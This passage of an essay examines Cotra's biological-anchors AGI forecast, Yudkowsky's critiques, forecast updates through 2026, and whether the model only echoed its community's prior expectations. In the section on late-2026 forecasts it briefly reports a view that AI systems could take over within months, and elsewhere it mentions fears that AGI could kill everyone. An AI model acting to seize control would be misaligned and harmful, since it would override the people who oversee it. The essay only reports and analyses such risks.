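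But Cotra's horizon describes the experience a model learns from in training, not the length of tasks it can complete afterwards. Language models get most of their training by predicting the next fragment of text, a horizon of about one second, and they now succeed at tasks lasting hours. This is evidence that training on short horizons produces more capable models than she expected in 2020, and it supports her 2022 revision.

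Nobody can yet test the anchors, because nobody knows how much computation the first AGI will take to train. The data since 2020 show that effective compute is a useful measure of progress, but not that the amount needed for AGI can be estimated from the brain.

### Yudkowsky's predictions

Yudkowsky was most clearly right that Cotra's date was too late. Alexander reports that most forecasts for AGI now fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that later dates come mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. Cotra had put the chance of AGI arriving by the current median forecast at less than 10%.

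He was also right that the growth of knowledge would be harder to forecast than the growth of hardware. Cotra estimated spending and prices well for the first five years, but not algorithmic progress. Researchers have since found a way to measure that progress in units of computation, which he did not expect, but their measurements came too late to help her.

Events have given less support to his explanation of why AGI would come early. He expected researchers to replace the method in Cotra's calculation with one that used computation differently. Researchers still train large neural networks by gradient descent, and the results have mostly improved in line with earlier trends.

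In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning might remain the leading method until AGI arrived, but only if that happened before 2030. If AGI came in 2025, developers might use a method that some researchers already knew, and Cotra's model would have gone wrong somewhere else. He also wrote, marking his doubt with three question marks, that an AGI built by something as inefficient as gradient descent would probably come before 2040.

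Because of these exceptions, no events so far contradict him. If AGI arrives in 2028 from a large neural network, that will contradict neither his date nor his statement about methods. The prediction would fail only if deep learning were still the leading method many years from now. So the absence of a new paradigm by 2026 is weak evidence against him, and an early AGI built with existing methods would be weak evidence for his theory of how methods change.

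Alexander gives Yudkowsky more credit. He reads him as arguing that AGI would come before 2050 either because deep learning would pay off quickly or because researchers would find something better, and says the first of these happened. This reading is generous, since Yudkowsky mentioned the first possibility but didn't argue that it was likely, and mostly expected the opposite.

For example, he suspected that a brain-sized version of the exact GPT design, trained with 2021's techniques, would level off at about the ability of a GPT-4, which did not yet exist. Read strictly, this prediction is untested, because no developer has trained a GPT with 300 trillion parameters, and the systems that went far beyond GPT-4 also used newer training techniques.

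As a guess about how far research on the Transformer would go, it was wrong. Developers kept the architecture, enlarged it and improved its training, and progress continued past GPT-4.

Yudkowsky also wrongly doubted that mixture-of-experts would lead anywhere. Many leading models now use it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, so it takes much less computation to train and run than an ordinary network of its size. The mistake barely weakens his argument, because he offered the technique as an example of the savings researchers might find. But it shows how hard it is to predict which ones they will find, even for someone confident that they will find some.

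Yudkowsky did better in a disagreement with Christiano. In late 2021 they discussed whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Yudkowsky gave this a probability of more than 16%, and Christiano less than 8%. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold.

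Both men had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it at least twice the probability. By Bayes' rule, the result should at least double an observer's odds that Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one. It supports his view that AI abilities could arrive abruptly, but a single result is weak evidence about the date of AGI. It also doesn't support his expectation of a new paradigm, because the winning systems were large neural networks.

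### Are reasoning models a new paradigm?

The best candidate for a change of method since 2021 is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Reasoning models also use much more computation to answer each question.

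Progress on METR's measure sped up at about the same time. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that the length of task AI systems can complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computation and so can no longer expand as quickly.

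Alexander calls this one of only two sharp bends in the history of AI progress, along with the faster growth of training runs from about 2010. He does not consider it the kind of insight Yudkowsky predicted. He also thinks it was probably too small to explain much of Cotra's error of many orders of magnitude.

Yudkowsky's own account of earlier paradigms makes the answer less clear, because he distinguished them by how AI uses computation. Chess programs used it to search through possible moves, while deep learning uses most of it in training. Reasoning models move some of it back to when the system is answering, which is the kind of change he described. He also said that even a small shift within deep learning would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it reduced the computation needed much faster than she assumed.

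By that lower standard, reasoning models probably qualify. But his argument for early AGI relied on researchers replacing the training of huge networks with something that needed less compute, and reasoning models are huge networks with an extra stage of training. They let developers get more out of Cotra's route to AGI, but they haven't replaced it. If a change this modest counts as a new paradigm, almost any three decades of research would contain one, so predicting one is not very informative. The definition of "paradigm" would also be as adjustable as the informal parameters he suspected in Cotra's model.

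### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts have shifted earlier throughout 2026. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

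The largest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people in this dispute mean by AGI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

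Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had multiplied Anthropic's rate of progress by 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

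They checked the conclusion in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI systems' research judgement in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that AI company staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, but adding a second condition about the speed of progress in May makes the median later. These methods rely on much of the same evidence about a few companies, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent. The group also could not say with confidence why its earlier model had been wrong.

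The shortest well-known forecast was somewhat too early over its first year, which is a reason for some caution. Kokotajlo and others published it in April 2025 as *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later data raised this to about 75%. At the 65% rate, the scenario's transition from fully automated programming to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. If these dates are even roughly right, Cotra's forecast was still decades too late.

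Others have moved in the same direction without going as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people who changed their forecasts in November were responding to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier. He also reports that Christiano now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

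Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts of AI progress for the coming year on 14 January 2026. By 5 March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". The post is about programming and does not update her 2022 median of 2040 for transformative AI, but Alexander guesses that she would now choose an earlier date.

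Current systems still fall short of AGI. In November Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

The verdict on Cotra's anchors will also depend on when AGI arrives. At the measured rate of growth, the largest training run at the end of 2027 will be equivalent to about 10³¹ FLOP using 2020 methods, or perhaps ten times that if progress continues at double its old speed. If that is enough for AGI, her typical requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP was at least a thousand times too high, and faster algorithms explain only part of her error. Her requirement may have been about right if AGI arrives in the early 2030s instead.

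## Does the charge of lateness show that the framework did not encode its community's expectations?

A sceptic can dismiss Cotra's forecast without examining its anchors by arguing that the people behind it already expected AGI soon. On this view, they built a model with many inputs that nobody could measure, and it produced roughly the date they had in mind. If so, the result reflects only the community prior, meaning what the people around Cotra expected before she built the model.

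Yudkowsky's critique looks like a ready answer. He belongs to the same broad community and has worried about AGI for longer than almost anyone in it, yet he thought Cotra's date was much too late. But whether this answers the sceptic depends on which of three claims the sceptic is making:

- The community wanted AGI to come early, and Cotra chose inputs that gave an early date.
- Cotra and her colleagues already expected AGI around a particular date, and this guided their choices wherever the evidence ran out.
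- They wanted a date that other people would find reasonable, whatever they expected themselves.

Scott Alexander raised a similar worry in his 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten. Most of Cotra's numbers were rough guesses, and her anchors spanned 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six gave dates within 20 years of 2050. Other forecasters, using other methods or no method at all, also tended to say about 2050. Alexander imagines an optimist who replies that good methods converge on the truth, as hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem do, and a pessimist who suspects that everyone was adjusting their numbers to reach the same comfortable date.

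### What people expected

The table gives the expectations of some of the people involved, along with two outside comparisons.

| Who | When | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Eight staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | 2017 | AGI in 2034 |
| 352 AI experts surveyed by Katja Grace and colleagues | Before Cotra's report | AI better than humans at all tasks in 2062 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI in 2052 |
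| Kokotajlo | Around 2021, from memory | Transformative AI in about 2030 |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI in about 2060 |
| Several people Karnofsky knew who had used Cotra's analysis | 2021 | Transformative AI by 2036 or earlier |
| Yudkowsky | 2021 | None given, but apparently well before 2050 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 2022 | AGI in about 2052 |

These people were not all forecasting the same thing. Matthew Barnett, who tested Platt's law, pointed out in December 2025 that Cotra had defined transformative AI by its effect on economic growth. By that definition, he still considered 2050 a reasonable median, and his own was about 2045. The forecasters on Metaculus may also have read Cotra's report, so their agreement with her is weak evidence that she was right, although the AI experts answered before the report existed.

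The first row comes from an exercise that Toby Ord described in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky's December 2025 post. Each participant drew a curve of the probability of AGI by each future year, without seeing anyone else's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three times), 2035, 2054 and 2079. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, remembered that many others at the time, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy staff, expected AGI within 10 to 20 years. His impression was that people around Open Philanthropy generally had shorter timelines than those in Cotra's report.

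Yudkowsky remembers the foundation's leaders differently. He says that those who disagreed with a 30-year median mostly favoured a longer one, which fits Karnofsky's 2060. Cotra's date was 18 years later than the Oxford median and eight years earlier than her colleague Karnofsky's. Anyone who says that she restated her community's prior therefore has to specify which group's prior they mean.

Yudkowsky's expectation is the hardest to establish. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though he said then that the bet was not very serious. Taken literally, the bet implies that he saw at least an even chance of very powerful AI before that date. In December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he guessed that simply scaling it up would not produce AGI. He added that parents conceiving a child that month "may have a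 fair chance" of seeing the child reach kindergarten, in about 2028.

A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* argued that these remarks amount to a median between 2028 and 2030. The commenter would judge Yudkowsky's forecast better than Cotra's if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself arrives before 2037, and worse otherwise. The commenter admitted that both remarks were partly jokes, but thought that nobody should be rewarded for only joking about dates. Another commenter replied that reward and punishment were irrelevant, because the question was whether Yudkowsky had made that prediction. The bet shows that Yudkowsky was willing to be associated with a date more than 20 years earlier than Cotra's, but he never defended 2030 as a forecast.

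### Did the community want an early date?

Alexander's 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten lists several accusations that he says everyone who forecasts AI hears. These include that forecasters are trying to create hype, and that they predict early dates for AGI so that it will arrive in time to make them immortal.

Cotra's choices do not fit the claim that she wanted an early date. She assumed slower algorithmic progress than the fastest measured rate, although she could have cited a published study for that rate. This makes the date about seven years later in the simplified version of her calculation. She also assumed that an AI would need ten times as much computation as a brain. In her formula, this raises the computation needed to train a neural network by a factor of about 60, which adds another seven years. She also removed probability from the training runs that needed the least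 computation, which could only make the forecast later.

At least one choice made the date earlier, by about four years. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, although it had recently taken three or four. She had reasons for all these assumptions, so none of them proves a motive. But someone trying to reach an early date is unlikely to have made so many choices that delayed it.

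The direction of these choices is better evidence about bias than the lateness of the result. Suppose a careful forecaster with no preferences would have predicted 2070 from the evidence available in 2020, wishful thinking moved the forecast to 2052, and AGI arrives in 2030. The forecast would be 22 years too late and also biased toward early dates. To detect the bias, we would have to compare Cotra's forecast with the one she would have made without wishful thinking, and we cannot infer that from the date AGI arrives.

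This community also has no obvious reason to want AGI soon. Many of its members fear that AGI will kill everyone, and a later arrival would give them more time to prevent that. Some may have hoped that an early date would bring money and attention to their work. But the sceptic would find that motive hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's complaint that Cotra's date made people less worried than they should have been.

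### Did the authors' own expectations set the inputs?

Yudkowsky's critique gives more support to the second claim. If a brain's computation gives no information about AGI, as he argues, any information in Cotra's date must have come from somewhere else. The obvious candidates are the weights she gave the anchors and her adjustments to them, which she described as matters of judgement.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 reply to the retrospective, illustrates the problem with an admittedly ridiculous example. A government economist predicts growth of 2.5%. The low end of the forecast allows for the return of Christ, which would free people from work and end the economy, and the high end allows for aliens who share their technology. The chancellor defends the economist by saying that these possibilities cancel out. The prime minister should still distrust the 2.5%, because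 the same person produced all three numbers. Alexander had argued, much like the chancellor, that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel and leave a brain-sized network in the middle. If the anchors mean little, a forecaster can put the middle almost anywhere by changing the weights.

This shows that an existing expectation could have determined the date. Karnofsky's record is some evidence about whether it did. In 2016, when he was overseeing Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, he put the chance of AGI before 2036 above 10% and said this was important to how highly he ranked the subject. In November 2021, more than a year after Cotra's report, he gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. He later said, in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that the 2021 figures described his view at the time "and broadly for several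 years before that too".

Cotra's report seems to have given Karnofsky better reasons for roughly the view he already held. Similarly, Alexander wrote in 2022 that her forecast was too close to what he already believed for him to worry about updating. This is the best evidence that the forecast matched what at least some of the report's most prominent readers already expected.

The agreement between Karnofsky's estimate and Cotra's does not show that prior expectations produced her result. Karnofsky did not set Cotra's inputs, and two estimates can agree because both respond sensibly to the same evidence. To show that Cotra's expectations came first, critics would need to know what she believed before she built the model. Yudkowsky and the commenters who side with him cite no record of this.

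The forecast's largest error was assuming too slow a rate of algorithmic progress, which can also be explained more simply by the studies Cotra read. Somebody with no expectations at all could have read the same studies and made much the same mistake.

An expectation could still have affected how carefully Cotra checked her work. People tend to look harder for errors when a result surprises them. Cotra had spent little time on algorithmic progress, and a median near 2050 would not have surprised many of her colleagues. If the first version of the spreadsheet had given 2032, she might have looked for a mistake and found that the rate of algorithmic progress was uncertain. This is conjecture, but it could have happened without any dishonesty, and every input would still have looked defensible.

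### Did a wish to sound reasonable set them?

The third claim implies that the forecast would err on the late side. If AGI is going to arrive early and most people find early dates absurd, a forecaster who wants to be believed will give a date that is too late. The evidence that Cotra's date was too late therefore favours this explanation over a wish for early dates, but not over an honest mistake about algorithms, which would also have made the date too late.

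The burden-of-proof adjustment is the strongest evidence here. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky contrasts this adjustment with using the dates that seem most reasonable from the report alone, so something other than the calculation affected his forecast and Cotra's. But people can apply a burden of proof because dramatic claims usually turn out to be false, even if they don't care how they will sound.

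The commenter who supposed that Cotra had tuned the anchors' weights to get a believable median gave no evidence for it. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* made the same suggestion less kindly, saying that any bureaucracy can find somebody who will quite sincerely write a 169-page report with a conclusion that "doesn't shock the bureaucracy". This commenter offered a theory about organisations but no facts about how Cotra worked.

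Yudkowsky holds a similar theory. When Owen Cotton-Barratt described the reports as earnest attempts to find the truth, Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but thought Open Philanthropy's staff did not realise how hard it is to form beliefs about timelines without being influenced by "what plays well with our funders and friends". He also recalls staff telling him that Cotra's report represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should address that view if it wanted a grant. His recollection is evidence that her date affected who got money, but not of how she arrived at the date.

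A commenter's recollection in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* bears more directly on whether people were hiding early dates. The commenter describes a private talk in 2018, hosted by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in without also concluding that it was dangerous. If the recollection is accurate, some people near the foundation said less about early dates in public than in private, which fits what MacAskill remembers.

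The hosts' reason was strategic, though, and not about looking respectable. The talk also took place two years before Cotra's report, and the commenter could not name the speakers. Another commenter had heard that academics dismissed MIRI as cranks and that Open Philanthropy worried about its credibility as a result. This account is second-hand, and it concerns the foundation's reputation more than its forecasts of when AGI would arrive.

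Some evidence points the other way. A researcher at a centre that Open Philanthropy funded remembers one of the foundation's staff refusing to say what they believed when asked, because the foundation did not want grantees to adapt their opinions to its own. Open Philanthropy also published reports with very different forecasts. Its report on semi-informative priors gave only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, while Davidson's 2023 model had a median of 2043.

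Davidson's report was essentially finished before ChatGPT appeared, according to an engineer who worked on the model. It came out two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic might think that the foundation waited until early dates were respectable. Another commenter doubted that a large, dysfunctional organisation could have noticed the change in opinion, altered its strategy and polished a long report in two months.

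The answer also depends on whose expectations Cotra would have been trying to meet. In 2020 she predicted a $1 billion training run by 2025. Two years later, the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, and the largest of 2030 to cost $100 million. A forecast meant to sound reasonable to people like them would have predicted much less spending. A date near 2050 was much easier to accept inside Open Philanthropy, where it fell between Karnofsky's median and those of the advisers who expected AGI sooner.

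Yudkowsky suspected that even the superforecasters had adjusted their answers to please Open Philanthropy. He pointed to a contest in which the foundation had invited people to change its mind about AI. By his account, all the prize money went to critics who argued for later dates or lower risk. Superforecasters could have concluded that the foundation wanted that kind of disagreement. One commenter replied that it was just as easy to argue that the foundation wanted outsiders to be more extreme so that it would look moderate. The commenter thought it simpler to suppose that most of the world had underestimated AI. Yudkowsky accepted that superforecasters might just be bad at forecasting AI.

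This exchange shows why the social-pressure hypothesis is hard to test. Critics can interpret agreement with the foundation as deference and disagreement as the kind it secretly wanted. Unless they say in advance which dates the pressure should produce, they can explain any result. The hypothesis could still be true, and a forecaster might respond to such pressure without noticing it.

### The premise that both sides shared

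A sceptic from outside the community could also reply that Yudkowsky, Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo all thought AGI was likely to arrive this century, and that they read one another's work, posted on the same websites and knew many of the same people. Their disagreement over whether it would arrive around 2030 or 2050 cannot show that this shared belief was correct or came from independent evidence.

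This is a good reply. Much of the confidence in Cotra's model that transformative AI will arrive this century depends on her judgement that there was a 90% chance that at least one of her anchors would be enough. If she had put this at 50% and kept the anchors' relative weights the same, her probability of transformative AI by 2100 would have fallen from 78% to about 43%, and the forecast's median would no longer have fallen within this century. She wrote that she could not see how to defend a figure that low, but someone from a community with different assumptions might have found it easy to defend.

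Yudkowsky did attack part of this premise, because he thought the method in Cotra's calculation would probably not produce AGI at all. But he expected researchers to find another method, so he still shared the community's larger expectation. He and Cotra disagreed about how and when AGI would be built, while many people outside the community doubted that anyone would build it within their lifetimes.

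Karnofsky thought that Yudkowsky mostly argued with people who expected transformative AI at least as early as he did. Karnofsky saw Cotra's report as a tool for people who assumed that AGI was nowhere near and could be ignored. Moving such readers to a median of 2052 would change their view a great deal, even if the date was still too late. Cotra describes a similar divide in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She says that many people expect the world to change about as much between 2025 and 2050 as it did between 2000 and 2025, even if they think that AGI will arrive in 2030. She sees a good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from that of hunter-gatherers.

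The premise had support from outside the community. The experts in Grace's survey gave a median of 2062, although their answers depended heavily on the question's wording. A 2017 paper for Finland's foreign ministry, which a commenter quotes in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. According to the paper, the sample was small and the respondents may not have been typical. AI researchers also have their own reasons to believe in their field, but they came to expect AGI this century without Cotra's calculation, and many had no connection to her community.

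### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be a dated record of what Cotra expected before she built the model. If her private median was already about 2050, the second explanation would be much more plausible. If it was about 2035, she may have moved to a later date because it sounded more reasonable or because the calculation persuaded her. If it was about 2080, the calculation probably changed her mind, and the charge that it only restated her prior would be false.

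The Oxford exercise shows that people can make such records with little effort. After reading about the confidential talk in 2018, one commenter wished that people would publish hashes of beliefs they could not reveal. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a document. Publishing it reveals nothing about the contents, but when the author later releases the document, anyone can check that it produces the same code and so has not changed.

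Earlier versions of Cotra's spreadsheet would also help. If changing one input moved the date to 2035, they could show whether she then changed another that moved it back. One such change could be innocent, but a series of them would suggest that she had a date in mind. Any assumption she fixed before seeing any dates could not have been a reaction to them.

Researchers could also recruit new forecasters, including economists, AI engineers and members of the rationalist community, and ask each for a median date. Each person would then choose values for Cotra's inputs without seeing the resulting year. If the calculated dates closely followed the original guesses, the model would mostly be reflecting the forecasters' expectations. If people with very different guesses got similar dates, the inputs would be affecting the result independently of those expectations. Hobbhahn came closest to this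 when he collected his disagreements with Cotra before working out which way they moved the date, but he was one person and already knew her result.

Cotra's 2022 revision offers a partial test. When she changed her assumptions, she let her median move from 2052 to 2040, though somebody determined to stay near 2050 could have found reasons to offset the changes. She published the new date in August, about three months before ChatGPT made early dates much more acceptable to the public. But she attributed most of the revision to further thought and conversations, not to events. If the people she talked to already expected AGI sooner than she did, the move to 2040 could reflect either their arguments or just their opinions.
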